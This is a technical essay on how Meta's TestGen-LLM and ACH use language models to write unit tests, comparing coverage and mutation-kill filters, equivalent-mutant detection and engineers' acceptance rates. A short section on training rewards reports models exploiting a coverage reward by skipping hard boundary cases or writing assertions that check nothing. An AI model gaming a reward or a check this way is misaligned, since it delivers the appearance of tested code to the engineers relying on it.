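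They also defend tests without assertions, because the implicit oracle still detects a crash. Suppose an engineer removes the null check from `canView` and writes `viewer!!.id`, which makes Kotlin throw an exception when `viewer` is null. A test that calls `canView(null, post)` would then fail, and the engineer would learn of the mistake before release. This helps when code had no tests before. In one case, a model produced a series of tests without assertions, each covering a substantial function that no test had reached before.

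Alshahwan and colleagues did not add these tests to the code base. They suggest giving the tests to engineers as unfinished drafts, because adding an assertion takes much less work than writing a test from scratch. This is a sensible use, but it requires a filter that detects unfinished tests, and TestGen-LLM had none.

A simple check of the text would find many of these weak tests. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models rebuild whole programs, lists rules for spotting weak tests. The rules flag tests that have no assertions, tests whose assertions are always true, tests that catch and ignore errors, and tests whose assertions check too little, such as only the length of a result. TestGen-LLM could have applied similar rules before its first build, with almost no extra computation, and set the flagged tests aside as drafts.

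Rules of this kind cannot recognise every useless assertion. Consider this one:

```kotlin
assertNotNull(canView(null, post))
```

`canView` always returns true or false, never null, so the assertion passes whichever it returns. A rule that looks for missing assertions would accept this test. To detect the problem, a program would have to determine which values `canView` can return, or change its return value and check whether the test fails.

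### What the filters select for

A low yield makes these weaknesses more important. Let a be the share of candidates that have no useful assertion, s₀ the share of those that pass every filter, and s₁ the share of all other candidates that pass. The share of survivors without a useful assertion is then:

a·s₀ / (a·s₀ + (1 − a)·s₁)

One reason to expect s₀ to be larger than s₁ is that an assertion gives a test another way to fail. The model may have predicted the wrong result, and TestGen-LLM discards every test that fails. Suppose 5% of candidates have no useful assertion, and 12% of these pass, compared with 4% of the others. About 14% of the surviving tests would then have no useful assertion, nearly three times the share among the candidates.

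The effect would be much smaller if 80% of the other candidates passed. Tests without a useful assertion would then make up only 6% of the survivors, even if all of them passed. When most candidates fail, the survivors can differ greatly from the model's usual output, and they share the properties that the filters measure.

A test that asserts the exact contents of a returned object is more likely to be wrong than one that asserts only that the object exists, so the pass filter is more likely to reject the precise test. The coverage filter does not offset this, because it gives both tests the same result if they run the same lines.

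In the Instagram deployment, reviewers rejected one of the 17 diffs in November and one of the 42 in December because the test had no assertion. That is about 3% of the diffs, a rough sign that few tests with no assertion got through the filters. But these counts leave out any weak assertions that reviewers accepted. Alshahwan and colleagues also did not report how many of the discarded candidates lacked assertions, so their figures do not show whether the filters raised the share of tests without them.

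### Missing and weak assertions in newer tests

Tests without assertions are probably less common with newer tools. In *Testing with AI Agents*, Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) found a median of two assertions in tests by coding agents and one in tests by people in nine TypeScript projects. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) examined changes to 391 Java projects between January 2025 and April 2026. Of the tests added in changes involving a coding agent, 6.4% had no assertion or other explicit check, compared with 10.6% in changes with no detectable agent.

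Part of that difference may come from how the researchers counted. They looked for checks only in the body of each test, and people more often put checks in separate helper functions (24.8% of tests against 20.6%). The tests without checks were also concentrated in a small number of changes. Still, it is hard to treat missing checks as a fault peculiar to language models, because human-written tests lack them at least as often. A coverage filter would accept those tests too.

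Weak assertions are a more persistent problem. Shi and colleagues measured them by changing what a function returned and checking whether an assertion in the generated tests failed. They excluded return values that the tests never reached and did not count a crash as a detection. On average, the tests detected 84% of the changed return values. The detection rate was highest for true-or-false values (90%) and lower for collections such as lists (71%).

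The tests were worst at detecting changes to the contents of objects. When the researchers replaced the values inside an object with defaults, the tests detected only 53 of 163 changes (33%). When they replaced the whole object with null, the tests detected 83%. Models often wrote tests that checked that a function returned something but not what it contained. Such a test of a function that returns a user's privacy settings would cover the code but still pass if every setting were reset to its default.

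In the same experiment, the models' tests covered true and false values in about 93% of the cases where these applied, but null inputs in only 35% and negative numbers in 24%. A coverage filter can help if the code handles the special case on its own line, as the original `canView` does. In the one-line version, testing with a null viewer instead of a non-null one adds no coverage.

### Coverage as a training target

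TestGen-LLM only selected from what its models wrote. Researchers who train models to write tests have found that a coverage reward can change what the models produce. In *CVeDRL* (2026), a reward that rose in direct proportion to coverage led a model to favour ordinary inputs and overlook many boundary conditions. The researchers attributed this to the small extra reward for covering the last, hardest lines. They replaced the reward with a curve that rises steeply near full coverage:

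r = (e^(αc) − 1) / (e^α − 1)

Here c is the share of code covered, between 0 and 1, and α sets how steep the curve is. With α = 5, covering half of the code gives about 8% of the full reward, compared with 50% under a proportional reward. The model put more effort into hard-to-reach code with this curve. The curve encourages running unusual cases, but it still gives no credit for checking their results.

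Huang, Harman (who also worked on TestGen-LLM) and colleagues left coverage out of the reward in *Ockhamareto* (2026). The reward gives a weight of 80% to the share of mutants that the tests kill and 20% to the share of tests that pass on the correct code. They excluded coverage because they expected a model to exploit it with assertions such as `f(x) is not None`, which run a line without checking what it does. They did not test this expectation by training a model on coverage for comparison.

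Their results show that coverage can rise without being a target. On their main benchmark, training raised the statement coverage of a small model's tests from 21.6% to 63.1%, and the share of mutants they killed from 14.5% to 49.9%. Meta had already made a similar change in ACH, which reports any additional coverage but does not require it. Harman and colleagues describe coverage as something to "track, but do not target".

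## How ACH turns a written concern into planted faults and tests

ACH starts from a kind of fault rather than an uncovered line. It plants faults in a class, keeps a faulty version only if every existing test still passes on it, and then asks a language model for a test that fails on that version. Google and Facebook (now Meta) had already built systems that planted faults, but engineers still had to write the tests.

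### Mutation testing at Google and Facebook

Google runs more than 500 million tests a day on a code base of about two billion lines. *State of Mutation Testing at Google* (Ivankovic, 2018) calls traditional mutation analysis "computationally prohibitive". Google's system therefore plants faults only in lines that a code change adds or alters. It also skips lines that no test executes, because every fault there would survive.

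The quality of the mutants was as much of a problem as their number. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale*, report that Google's developers at first judged 85% of the mutants they saw to be unproductive, meaning plainly equivalent to the original or not worth a test. One typical mutant cuts the initial capacity of a list from 64 items to 16. A test could detect this change, but it would check an internal detail and fail whenever someone adjusted the capacity for a good reason. Google used developers' feedback to write rules for skipping such code, including logging statements, and capped the number of mutants in each review. The share of mutants judged productive rose from 15% to 89% over six years.

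Facebook built Mutation Monkey to plant more realistic faults. *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (Beller, Wong and colleagues, 2020) explains that the system learned fault patterns by reversing bug fixes, including more than 18,000 fixes for crashes in Facebook's mobile apps. The most common pattern in the crash data was the removal of a null check like the one in `canView`. Over two months, Mutation Monkey planted 15,493 faults in recently changed Java code, and Facebook's tests missed well over half of them.

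The researchers then showed surviving mutants to 26 developers. Of these, 22 agreed that the mutant exposed a gap in the tests, but only about half that many planned to add a test. One was working on code that Facebook was about to retire, and another pointed out that the mutant only changed a value sent to a log. Some wanted the tool to add the tests itself, with one asking, "Why not just add those unit test?"

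### Planting the fault

ACH adds tests by prompting a language model separately to plant a fault, compare two versions of a class, and write a test. In the 2024 deployment, Llama 3.1 70B handled all three prompts, and conventional programs compiled, ran and filtered its output between them.

ACH starts with a concern written in plain text. Foster and colleagues list several possible sources, including past faults, user requirements, technical constraints and the law. For the privacy deployment, they used faults that Meta had already found during development. According to Meta, the description can be incomplete or even contradict itself.

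The fault-planting prompt contains the description, the class under test, the existing test class and a diff that serves as an example of the fault. It asks the model to rewrite the class so that every method contains a typical bug causing a similar privacy violation, and to put comments around each altered part. Suppose that an earlier change to the app let people go on reading a post after its author had removed them from the audience. Given that diff and `canView`, the model might return this:

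```kotlin
fun canView(viewer: User?, post: Post): Boolean {
    if (viewer == null)
        return false
    return true     // was: viewer.id in post.audience
}
```

ACH compiles the mutated class and runs the existing tests on it. If Ana's test is the only one, it still passes, so ACH keeps the mutant. If the test class already contained Ben's test, that test would fail, and ACH would discard the mutant and could try another.

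ACH applies this check to the class as a whole. If the model follows the prompt literally, a class with ten methods comes back with ten faults, and ACH rejects all ten if even one doesn't compile or is caught by an existing test.

Unlike Google's system, ACH can plant faults in code that no test executes, so some of its mutants survive only because no test runs them. That suits a tool meant to write the missing tests, but Google's developers would have learned little from such mutants that they couldn't already learn from a coverage report.

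The prompt shows the model the existing tests but doesn't ask it to evade them. Showing them may be enough. In the experiments of *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), models that saw the tests produced subtler faults than models that saw only the code, and even a few tests helped. Generating mutants this way took far more computing than running mutmut, a rule-based tool. The researchers still preferred the language model based on the cost per useful, verified fault, because reviewing mutmut's output took people so much time.

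### Comparing the two versions and writing the test

A mutant that passes every existing test may be a fault that the tests miss or no fault at all. ACH first compares the text of the original and mutated classes and drops exact copies. It then shows both versions to the model and asks whether they will always do exactly the same thing. The model has to answer yes or no and, if no, explain how their behaviour could differ when run. For the mutant above, a good explanation would be that a logged-in user outside the audience can now read the post.

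If the model judges the versions to be different, ACH sends it the third prompt, which contains the original class, the mutated class and the existing test class. The model is instructed to extend the test class with tests that pass on the original and fail on the mutant. Comments still mark exactly where the fault is, so the model only has to find an input that exposes it and state the right result, as Ben's test does.

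The prompt describes the original class as "correct", but ACH cannot check this. If `canView` already contained a fault, ACH would be instructing the model to write a test that passes with that fault in place.

ACH's version of TestGen-LLM then keeps only the new tests that build, pass consistently on the original class and fail on the mutant. Afterwards, ACH discards the mutant, except for the copy in the diff summary.

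### From 31,677 mutants to 571 tests

Between October and December 2024, Foster and colleagues applied ACH to 10,795 Kotlin classes from Meta's Android apps and devices.

| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mutants generated | 31,677 | |
| Built and passed the existing tests | 9,095 | 29% of those generated |
| – identical to the original text | 2,246 | 25% of the 9,095 |
| – judged equivalent | 1,016 | 11% of the 9,095 |
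| – no verdict from the model | 1,173 | 13% of the 9,095 |
| – judged different | 4,660 | 51% of the 9,095 |
| Tests that passed every filter | 571 | 12% of the 4,660 |

ACH generated about three mutants per class because it stopped working on a class once one mutant built and passed. The 9,095 mutants therefore come from 9,095 different classes, or 84% of the total. Foster and colleagues chose this rule because they first wanted to learn whether a class had anything to do with privacy. If a test was relevant, they could return to that class and the code around it.

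An unchanged copy of a class always builds and passes its own tests, so it satisfies the rule, and in 2,246 classes ACH stopped at a "mutant" that contained no fault. ACH could have compared the mutant's text with the original before stopping, which takes almost no computing, and then tried again. Another attempt might not have helped in every class, though. A class that formats dates, for example, offers few opportunities for a privacy violation, so an unchanged copy may have been the most sensible output.

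Requiring a mutant to pass the existing tests favours equivalent mutants, which don't change the behaviour of the class, because it removes every real fault the tests catch but no equivalent mutants. Foster and colleagues estimate that about 3,900 of the 9,095 mutants changed the behaviour of the class, which would mean that more than half were equivalent or identical copies.

Foster and colleagues conclude that language models generate more equivalent mutants than rule-based tools, whose usual rate is 10% to 15%. But they measured ACH's rate after this check. Equivalent mutants make up about 16% of all 31,677 mutants. If the figures for rule-based tools also count every mutant generated, Llama 3.1's rate was barely higher than theirs, and the check explains most of the apparent difference.

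ACH's 571 tests equal 5.3% of the number of classes, 12% of the mutants that the model judged different from the original code, and about 15% of the mutants that probably were different. On WhatsApp, ACH produced 135 tests from 535 mutants judged different (25%), but on Meta's wearable devices it produced 45 from 1,314 (3%). Errors in judging equivalence cannot explain a gap this wide, because the estimated rates for mutants that really differed are 30% and 4%.

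Foster and colleagues call these results a baseline because they used a single model and simple prompts. A stronger model would probably return fewer broken or unchanged classes and write more tests that work. It could not as easily produce more real faults that escape a thorough set of existing tests, because whether a fault escapes depends on those tests as well as the model.

### How well the model recognised equivalent mutants

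No program can decide in every case whether two programs behave alike, so ACH's equivalence detector can make two kinds of mistake. If it labels a real fault as equivalent, ACH loses any test it might have written for that fault. If it labels an equivalent mutant as a real fault, ACH wastes computation on a mutant that no test can kill.

To measure both, Foster and colleagues checked 381 mutants by hand, about 95 each from Messenger, Instagram, WhatsApp and the wearable devices. All of them differed from the original in at least some text. The researchers found that 137 (36%) were equivalent. The table compares their judgement with the model's, counting "unsure" as "equivalent" because ACH treats the two alike:

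| | Model: equivalent or unsure | Model: different |
|---|---|---|
| Really equivalent | 65 | 72 |
| Really different | 17 | 205 |

Precision is the share of the mutants the model called equivalent that really were equivalent:

65 / (65 + 17) = 65/82 = 0.79

Recall is the share of the equivalent mutants that it found:

65 / (65 + 72) = 65/137 = 0.47

The table accounts for only 359 of the 381 mutants. The other 22 were not equivalent to the original, so their absence cannot affect recall. Precision would fall to 0.63 if the model had called all 22 equivalent.

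Foster and colleagues care more about precision, since they would rather waste computing than lose a test. By that reasoning, ACH probably discards mutants too readily when the model gives no definite answer. The sample included 24 such cases, and 15 of them did change the code's behavior. If ACH had relied only on definite answers, precision would have been 56/58, or 0.97. In the full deployment, ACH discarded 1,173 mutants without a definite answer. If the same proportion of these changed the code's behavior, ACH lost more than 700 mutants that a test might have killed, though 24 cases are a small basis for that estimate.

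Many of the missed equivalent mutants had a simple cause. In 93 of the 381 mutants, the model had added a comment announcing a bug and left the code alone. An equivalent for `canView` would be:

```kotlin
fun canView(viewer: User?, post: Post): Boolean {
    // Bug: lets people outside the audience read the post
    if (viewer == null)
        return false
    return viewer.id in post.audience
}
```

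The same model then had to judge whether this class behaved differently from the original. A language model reads comments, which a compiler ignores, along with the code, so a comment like this could lead it to conclude that the behavior differed.

To fix this, Foster and colleagues added a step to ACH that deletes every added comment, compares the texts again, and discards any mutant that is now identical to the original. With this step, they report a precision of 183/192 (0.95) and a recall of 183/191 (0.96).

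These figures measure the whole procedure, not the language model's judgement alone. They also come from a different set of 451 cases, which includes exact copies of the original that a text comparison can find without the model. The hand-checked sample shows the gain more clearly. All 93 comment-only mutants are equivalent, so deleting comments and comparing texts would have found 93 of the 137 equivalent mutants, a recall of 0.68, with no false alarms. On this sample, this simple rule has higher precision and recall than the language model.

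Foster and colleagues also attribute the high figures to the mutants, which tended either to change the code's behaviour obviously or to change only comments. The person checking them had to think noticeably longer about only 10 of the 381. The evaluation is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would recognise subtle equivalences, and the mutants may be less obvious in other languages or for concerns other than privacy.

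The researchers also counted a mutant as different from the original if it changed any value inside the code, even if the change never reached a result that a test could observe. For example, a mutant might miscalculate a number that the next line overwrites. No ordinary unit test can kill such a mutant, and some of the 4,660 mutants that ACH tried to kill may have been of this sort.

### Why reviewers do not see equivalent mutants

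At Google and Facebook, developers saw the surviving mutants and had to work out whether each one was a real gap in the tests. Petrović and colleagues note that evaluating and resolving a single mutant takes several minutes. Time spent on an equivalent mutant was wasted, because there was no test to write.

ACH shows engineers a mutant only alongside a test that has killed it. No test can kill an equivalent mutant, so engineers never see one, however poor the equivalence detector is. Without the detector, ACH would use more computing power, but engineers would have the same amount of work to review.

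The argument holds only if the mutant causes the test to fail. A flaky test can pass on the original and then fail by chance on an equivalent mutant. If ACH ran each test five times on the original and once on the mutant, a test that fails one run in ten would have a 6% chance of doing this. Beller and colleagues had partly solved a related problem by logging which tests executed the altered code, so that they could ignore failures in the others. Repeating the test on both versions would offer further protection.

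### Three guarantees and two hopes

Foster and colleagues list five assurances for ACH's tests. They call the first three in this table guarantees and describe the last two as aspirations.

| Assurance | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The test builds | The compiler accepts it |
| The test passes reliably | Repeated runs on the original class |
| The test catches a fault that no existing test catches | The existing tests pass on the mutant and the new test fails |
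| The test concerns the chosen issue | The description and example diff in the first prompt |
| The test matches the style of its neighbours | The existing test class in the prompts |

ACH can check each guarantee by running a program that gives a yes-or-no result. The guarantee of reliability is the weakest, for the same reason as in TestGen-LLM. The guarantee about faults is stronger, but it covers only the one mutant that ACH planted, so a test may still miss a different fault in the same method.

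Meta's announcement of ACH went further, promising tests "guaranteed to catch bugs that really matter". The filters cannot support this promise, because none of them measures whether a fault matters. The connection between the original concern and the final test depends on the model, which has to plant a fault that reflects the concern and then write a test about that concern rather than some side effect of the fault.

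In the `canView` example both steps succeed. But the model could also respond to the same concern by making `canView` crash for every viewer. ACH would accept a test that caught the crash if no existing test did, even though a crash exposes nobody's posts. Foster and colleagues found a milder form of this problem, in which some mutants belonged to the same general class of fault as the example diff but did not reproduce its specific fault. They had no reliable way to measure the similarity. They left engineers to judge the tests' relevance and style, and the engineers considered about a third of the tests relevant to privacy.

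### ACH after the 2024 deployment

In a September 2025 post, Meta wrote that it was extending ACH to more programming languages and to concerns other than privacy, and was looking into fine-tuning and better prompts to make the mutants more precise. The results in the post still came from the 2024 trial, as did those in InfoQ's January 2026 article, *Meta Applies Mutation Testing with LLM to Improve Compliance Coverage*.

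More recently, Becker and colleagues reported that ACH now runs within Meta's continuous integration system, which builds and tests the diffs that engineers submit. They also reused its method in their two systems for catching faults in new diffs. One of these replaces the written concern with one that a model infers from the diff, its title and its summary. The model works out what the engineer was trying to do and lists ways the attempt could go wrong. Each risk then becomes a mutant of the code as it stood before the change.

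For example, an engineer might submit a diff that lets logged-out visitors read public posts. One risk is that they will be able to read private posts too. The system would plant that fault in the old version of `canView` by making it return true whenever the viewer is null. It would then generate a test, much as ACH does, that passes on the old version and fails on the mutant:

```kotlin
assertFalse(canView(null, privatePost))
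```

Finally, it would run this test on the engineer's new code. A failure would suggest that the diff had introduced the leak the model had predicted.

The other system treats the engineer's diff as a planted fault, without inferring its purpose, and tries to generate a test that passes on the old code and fails on the new. This is simpler, but most diffs are meant to change behaviour, so a failing test has often detected only what the engineer intended. Thummala and colleagues report that Meta was still using both designs in October 2026.

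## What killing a planted fault proves about a test

A test has to do more to pass ACH's filter than to pass TestGen-LLM's. To add line coverage, it only has to run a line that no other test runs. To kill a mutant, it has to run the altered code with an input for which that code now behaves differently, and the difference must make the test fail.

A test that passes TestGen-LLM's filter enlarges L(T), the set of lines the tests execute, whereas a test that passes ACH's filter enlarges F(T), the set of faults the tests reveal, because it fails on at least one fault that the other tests miss.

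Take the mutant of `canView` that returns true for every logged-in viewer, and two tests that involve Ben, who is outside the post's audience:

```kotlin
canView(ben, post)                 // ignores the answer
assertFalse(canView(ben, post))    // expects a refusal
```

Both tests run only lines that Ana's test already runs, so a coverage filter discards both. ACH rejects the first, which passes on the mutant, and keeps the second.

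### Half of ACH's tests added no coverage

Tests like the second one were common in the 2024 deployment. Of ACH's 571 tests, 277 (49%) added no line coverage, so a coverage filter would have discarded them. The share was 36% for WhatsApp and 71% for Meta's wearable devices. Foster and colleagues treat the overall figure as an upper limit on the faults a coverage-only tool would miss, because another test that added coverage might have caught the same fault.

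The remaining 294 tests did add coverage, although ACH's prompts never ask for it. ACH can plant faults in code that no existing test runs, and a new test has to run that code to catch them. Foster and colleagues suggest raising coverage by planting many different faults in a method and prompting a model to write a test for each one.

In ACH, new coverage is a side benefit. Harman and colleagues advise tracking coverage without targeting it, which reflects a broader distinction between measurements worth watching and those that should become goals or performance indicators.

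### The comparison with TestGen-LLM

Foster and colleagues also measured how many of ACH's mutants TestGen-LLM's tests could kill.

| | TestGen-LLM | ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Classes for which it produced a test | 32% | 5.3% |
| Mutants killed, out of 4,660 judged different from the original | 2.0% | 12% |
| Mutants killed, out of about 3,900 that probably were different | 2.4% | 15% |

They conclude that tests written to kill mutants can also raise coverage, but that writing tests to raise coverage is not enough to kill mutants. However, the table exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of test, because 70% of the mutants that TestGen-LLM missed were in classes where it had no test. Those misses reflect how often TestGen-LLM failed to produce a test, rather than the quality of the tests it did produce.

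Foster and colleagues do not give a kill rate for the classes in which TestGen-LLM had a test. Their percentages imply a rough one:

- Mutants killed: 2.0% of 4,660, or about 93
- Mutants missed in classes with a test: 30% of the other 4,567, or about 1,370
- Kill rate in those classes: 93 / (93 + 1,370), or about 6%

The published rates for each platform imply about 114 kills instead of 93, which would raise the estimate to nearly 8%. So where TestGen-LLM had a test, it killed mutants at half of ACH's overall rate or slightly more, whereas the table suggests a sixth. ACH's rate in those classes was probably above 12%, since a class that one tool can write a test for is likely to be easier for the other too. On WhatsApp, for example, TestGen-LLM had tests for 44% of classes and ACH killed 25% of the mutants, each tool's highest figure for any platform.

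The choice of mutants favoured ACH as well. ACH showed its model each mutant and asked for a test that would kill it, while TestGen-LLM's model was not shown the mutants. ACH had also kept only mutants that survived the existing tests, so any TestGen-LLM test already in the code base could not kill any of them. TestGen-LLM did better on coverage, which it added in 32% of the classes, compared with less than 3% for ACH.

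Each tool therefore did better on the measure it used to select its tests. The comparison still shows that a gain in coverage guarantees little, because more than 90% of the mutants survived even in classes where TestGen-LLM had added a test.

### Adding mutants to the prompt

A laboratory experiment supports the same point with less difference between the two sides. In *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B write tests for 204 small Java methods. In one condition, the model received an ordinary prompt. In the other, a system called MutGen listed the mutants its tests had failed to kill and asked for tests that would kill them. The mutation score is the share of all mutants that the tests kill.

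| | Ordinary prompt | MutGen |
|---|---|---|
| Short programming problems: line coverage | 96.2% | 98.3% |
| Short programming problems: mutation score | 77.9% | 89.5% |
| Harder algorithmic problems: line coverage | 96.3% | 98.4% |
| Harder algorithmic problems: mutation score | 69.9% | 89.1% |

Coverage was close to its maximum in both conditions, so it hardly distinguished them, while the mutation scores differed by 12 and 19 percentage points. In an extreme case, the model's tests reached 100% line and branch coverage of a method but killed only 4% of its mutants.

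One method checks whether a date is valid, and one of its mutants wrongly rejects the first day of April. With an ordinary prompt, the model tended to try an impossible day, such as 0, and days well inside the month. The original and the mutant give the same answers for all of these, so a test has to use 1 April to tell them apart. The description of the mutant points the model to that date.

Unlike ACH, MutGen uses fixed rules to create mutants and starts without any existing tests. It also tries to kill as many mutants as possible, while ACH looks for one test per class about a chosen concern. The methods MutGen wrote tests for were self-contained, which makes them far easier to test than classes in Meta's apps. Like ACH, MutGen had an advantage in the comparison because the same tool supplied the mutants for its prompts and for the final score.

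MutGen also repairs failing tests. If a test expects one value and the code returns another, MutGen prompts the model to replace the expected value with the returned one. If `assertTrue` fails, the model changes it to `assertFalse`. This is harmless when the code is correct, as the reference solutions in the experiment should be. On faulty code, the repaired test would require the faulty behavior and could still kill mutants, so a mutation score doesn't show whether a test's expected results are correct.

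### Weak tests that kill mutants

The same thing can happen in ACH, because a kill shows only that a test can tell today's code from one altered version. Suppose `canView` already contains the mistake that lets logged-out visitors read every post, and ACH plants a second fault that lets in logged-in users outside the audience. A model might write this test:

```kotlin
assertTrue(canView(null, post))    // records the existing leak
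assertFalse(canView(ben, post))    // kills the mutant
```

Both assertions hold on the current code, and the second fails on the mutant, so ACH would keep the test.

A test with no useful assertion can also kill a mutant if the mutant crashes. The bare call `canView(null, post)` would kill a mutant that lacks the null check, and so would the same call inside `assertNotNull`. In both cases the test fails because of the exception, not because it checks the answer.

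Kills of this kind are common with rule-based mutants. *Understanding and Characterizing Mock Assertions in Unit Tests* (2025) reports that 240 human-written tests from large open-source Java projects killed 4,976 mutants, and still killed 2,515 of them (51%) after the researchers removed every assertion. *To Kill a Mutant* (2023) also found that crashes account for a substantial part of the test failures that kill mutants.

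ACH's share may be different, since it prompts the model for privacy violations and a crash rarely exposes anyone's data. But some of its mutants do cause crashes. Of the 60 tests that Foster and colleagues screened for one trial, 10 concerned only null pointer exceptions, the errors that occur when a program tries to use a missing object. ACH could identify many such cases with little extra work by recording whether each test failed at an assertion or because of an exception. It could report this to reviewers and keep the tests, since detecting a crash is still useful.

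Some mutants are also much easier to kill than others. If no existing test calls `canView`, ACH might keep a mutant that returns true for everyone, and almost any test that expects a refusal will kill it. This replacement for the final line is harder to catch:

```kotlin
return post.audience.isEmpty() || viewer.id in post.audience
```

An engineer could make this mistake by assuming that an empty audience means the post has no restrictions. Any logged-in user could then read a post after its author had removed every reader. Ana's and Ben's tests both pass on this mutant because their post has a non-empty audience. Only a test with an empty audience can kill it, but ACH's filter counts killing either mutant equally.

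A model that plants faults is better at finding gaps in the existing tests when it can see them, but the faults it plants are not necessarily hard to catch. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Gemini 3.1 Pro planted one fault in each of 164 short Python programs. When it saw the existing tests, 87.8% of its attempts produced a fault that those tests missed but a much larger set of tests caught, compared with 12.2% when it did not see them. Across the models and prompts, the typical fault of this kind made roughly 10% to 30% of the larger set fail, whether or not the model had seen the existing tests. A test could therefore catch many of these faults without being written specifically for them.

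ACH makes the mutant even easier to kill by prompting the model to put a fault in every method. If the model does so, a test can kill the mutant by catching any one of the faults. Suppose the class containing `canView` also has a method that formats a post's date. A test that catches only the date-formatting fault would pass the filter, even though the concern was people reading posts they should not see. The guarantee would still hold, because no existing test catches that fault. This may be one reason engineers judged only about a third of ACH's tests relevant to privacy.

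### Whether simple faults stand in for real ones

Engineers do not need protection against the exact mutant that ACH planted, because it will probably never occur. The usual argument for killing it anyway is the coupling effect hypothesis from the 1970s. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) summarises this as the idea that tests strong enough to kill simple mutants will probably kill complex ones too. If real faults behave like complex mutants, tests that kill many simple mutants should also catch many real faults.

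Ben's test shows why this is plausible. ACH kept it because it kills a mutant that returns true for every logged-in viewer. The test would also catch the mistake if an engineer reversed the audience check, or compared the viewer with the wrong list and Ben was on it, because each of these mistakes lets Ben in. A test that checks an important result can detect many faults that affect that result, even if its author had only one in mind.

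In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested the connection between killing planted faults and revealing real bugs. Their system, SMART, trains models to plant faults, called mutants, that resemble past bugs, and includes similar examples in the prompt. With a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, it generated about 28 mutants for each of 701 bugs in open-source Java projects. Of the tests that revealed a bug, 94% also killed at least one mutant.

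This result is encouraging, but it shows only that a test that catches a real bug usually kills one of many mutants in the same code. ACH relies on the reverse, that a test that kills one mutant is likely to catch a real bug. A test could kill 27 of the 28 mutants and still miss the bug.

Another of their measures is closer to what ACH needs. The Ochiai coefficient compares the tests that fail on a mutant with those that fail on a real bug. If A and B are these two sets of tests, the coefficient is:

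|A ∩ B| / √(|A| × |B|)

The Ochiai coefficient is 1 when the same tests catch both faults and 0 when no test catches both. If four tests catch the bug, four catch the mutant and only one catches both, it is 1/√(4 × 4), or 0.25. The average for SMART's mutants in the same experiment was 0.29. Most mutants were therefore poor substitutes for the specific bug, even though SMART had learned from mutants linked to real bugs. The researchers also warn that a high mutation score may only mean that the mutants were easy to kill.

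The hypothesis also supports a single test less strongly than a large collection. A collection that kills hundreds of varied mutants must check many results under many conditions, whereas an ACH test has to catch only one altered version of a class. The test may happen to kill other mutants too, which *Leveraging Propagated Infection to Crossfire Mutants* (2024) calls "crossfiring". In that study's experiments, however, surprisingly few individual assertions contributed to the kills. Much of the tests' strength came from combining several assertions and from failures that involved no assertion.

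*A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) argues that coupling holds among syntactic faults, such as a changed operator, but does not automatically extend to mistakes about what a program means in its field. ACH tries to reach beyond syntactic faults by describing a concern in words, but its unit tests still examine one class at a time. Suppose an author removes Ben from a post's audience, but Ben's app keeps displaying a saved copy without calling `canView` again. The tests of `canView` could all pass and kill every mutant of it, even though Ben can still read the post.

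### Do the scores track real bug detection?

Earlier research, mostly on human-written tests, had cast doubt on coverage and mutation scores as measures of how well tests find bugs. Larger collections of tests usually score better on both and also find more bugs. When researchers compared collections of the same size, the scores were much more weakly related to bug detection.

In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026), Zhao, Zhou and Cohen repeated the analysis with 101,123 tests written by language models, using the 318 Java methods and thirteen model configurations from their work on misguided tests. For each method, they counted a bug as detected if at least one test passed on the corrected code and failed on the faulty code. They calculated correlations, where 1 means two measures rise together perfectly and 0 means they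 have no linear relationship.

When the models had written their tests from correct code, the scores predicted well which models found more bugs. Across the thirteen configurations, branch coverage and the mutation score each had a correlation of 0.86 with bug detection. The correlation was 0.62 for statement coverage, which is close to the line coverage Meta uses. The results were similar for collections of equal size. At ten tests per method, the correlations were 0.86 for branch coverage and 0.83 for the mutation score.

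Mutation scores show no advantage over branch coverage in these figures, though thirteen data points are too few to tell which is better when the results are this close. A company could use either score to choose between models, but TestGen-LLM and ACH use their measurements to choose among tests, often from the same model. When Zhao and colleagues looked within each model, all the correlations were weak, and those for coverage were typically below 0.2.

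The weak correlations do not show that ACH's filter fails either. Zhao and colleagues compared randomly chosen groups of 100 methods, and some methods contain bugs that are much harder to detect than others. A group could have a high mutation score but few detected bugs because its bugs were hard to detect. To judge ACH's filter directly, researchers would have to check whether, among tests for the same class, those that kill a new mutant catch more real bugs than those that do not.

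When the models wrote tests from faulty code instead, coverage was only weakly related to whether the tests found the bug, both within models and across them. A test can run the faulty line and assert the wrong answer, so more coverage may produce more assertions that expect the faulty output.

Zhao and colleagues did not calculate mutation scores for this case, because the method requires tests that pass on the existing code, which excludes every test that exposes the bug.

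## What engineers accepted and rejected

Engineers must still approve every test that passes the filters. Alshahwan and colleagues report that engineers accepted 73% of TestGen-LLM's tests in late 2023, and Foster and colleagues report the same figure for ACH a year later. Both percentages cover only the tests that engineers reviewed, and both combine groups of engineers who accepted tests at very different rates.

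### TestGen-LLM: 74% of reviewed diffs, 58% of all diffs

Each TestGen-LLM diff contained one test, so engineers accepted or rejected the tests one at a time.

| Test-a-thon | Diffs | Accepted | Rejected or abandoned | Withdrawn | Never reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, November 2023 | 17 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Instagram, December 2023 | 42 | 36 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Facebook, December 2023 | 280 | 144 | 64 | 11 | 61 |
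| Total | 339 | 196 | 69 | 13 | 61 |

Engineers accepted 196 of the 265 diffs they reviewed, or 74%. The published rate of 73% may include the two withdrawn Instagram diffs among those reviewed, which would give 196 of 267. Engineers accepted 58% of all 339 diffs.

The main uncertainty is the 61 Facebook diffs that nobody reviewed. The engineers may have been too busy, or they may have glanced at the tests and found them uninteresting. The acceptance rate among diffs that were not withdrawn would be 79% if they had accepted all 61 and 60% if they had accepted none.

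The choice of denominator also affects comparisons with other tools. Alshahwan and colleagues compare TestGen-LLM's 73% acceptance rate favourably with the 50% for SapFix, an earlier Meta system that recommended bug fixes. If that 50% is a share of all the fixes SapFix proposed, the comparable figure for TestGen-LLM is 58%, or 51% on Facebook alone.

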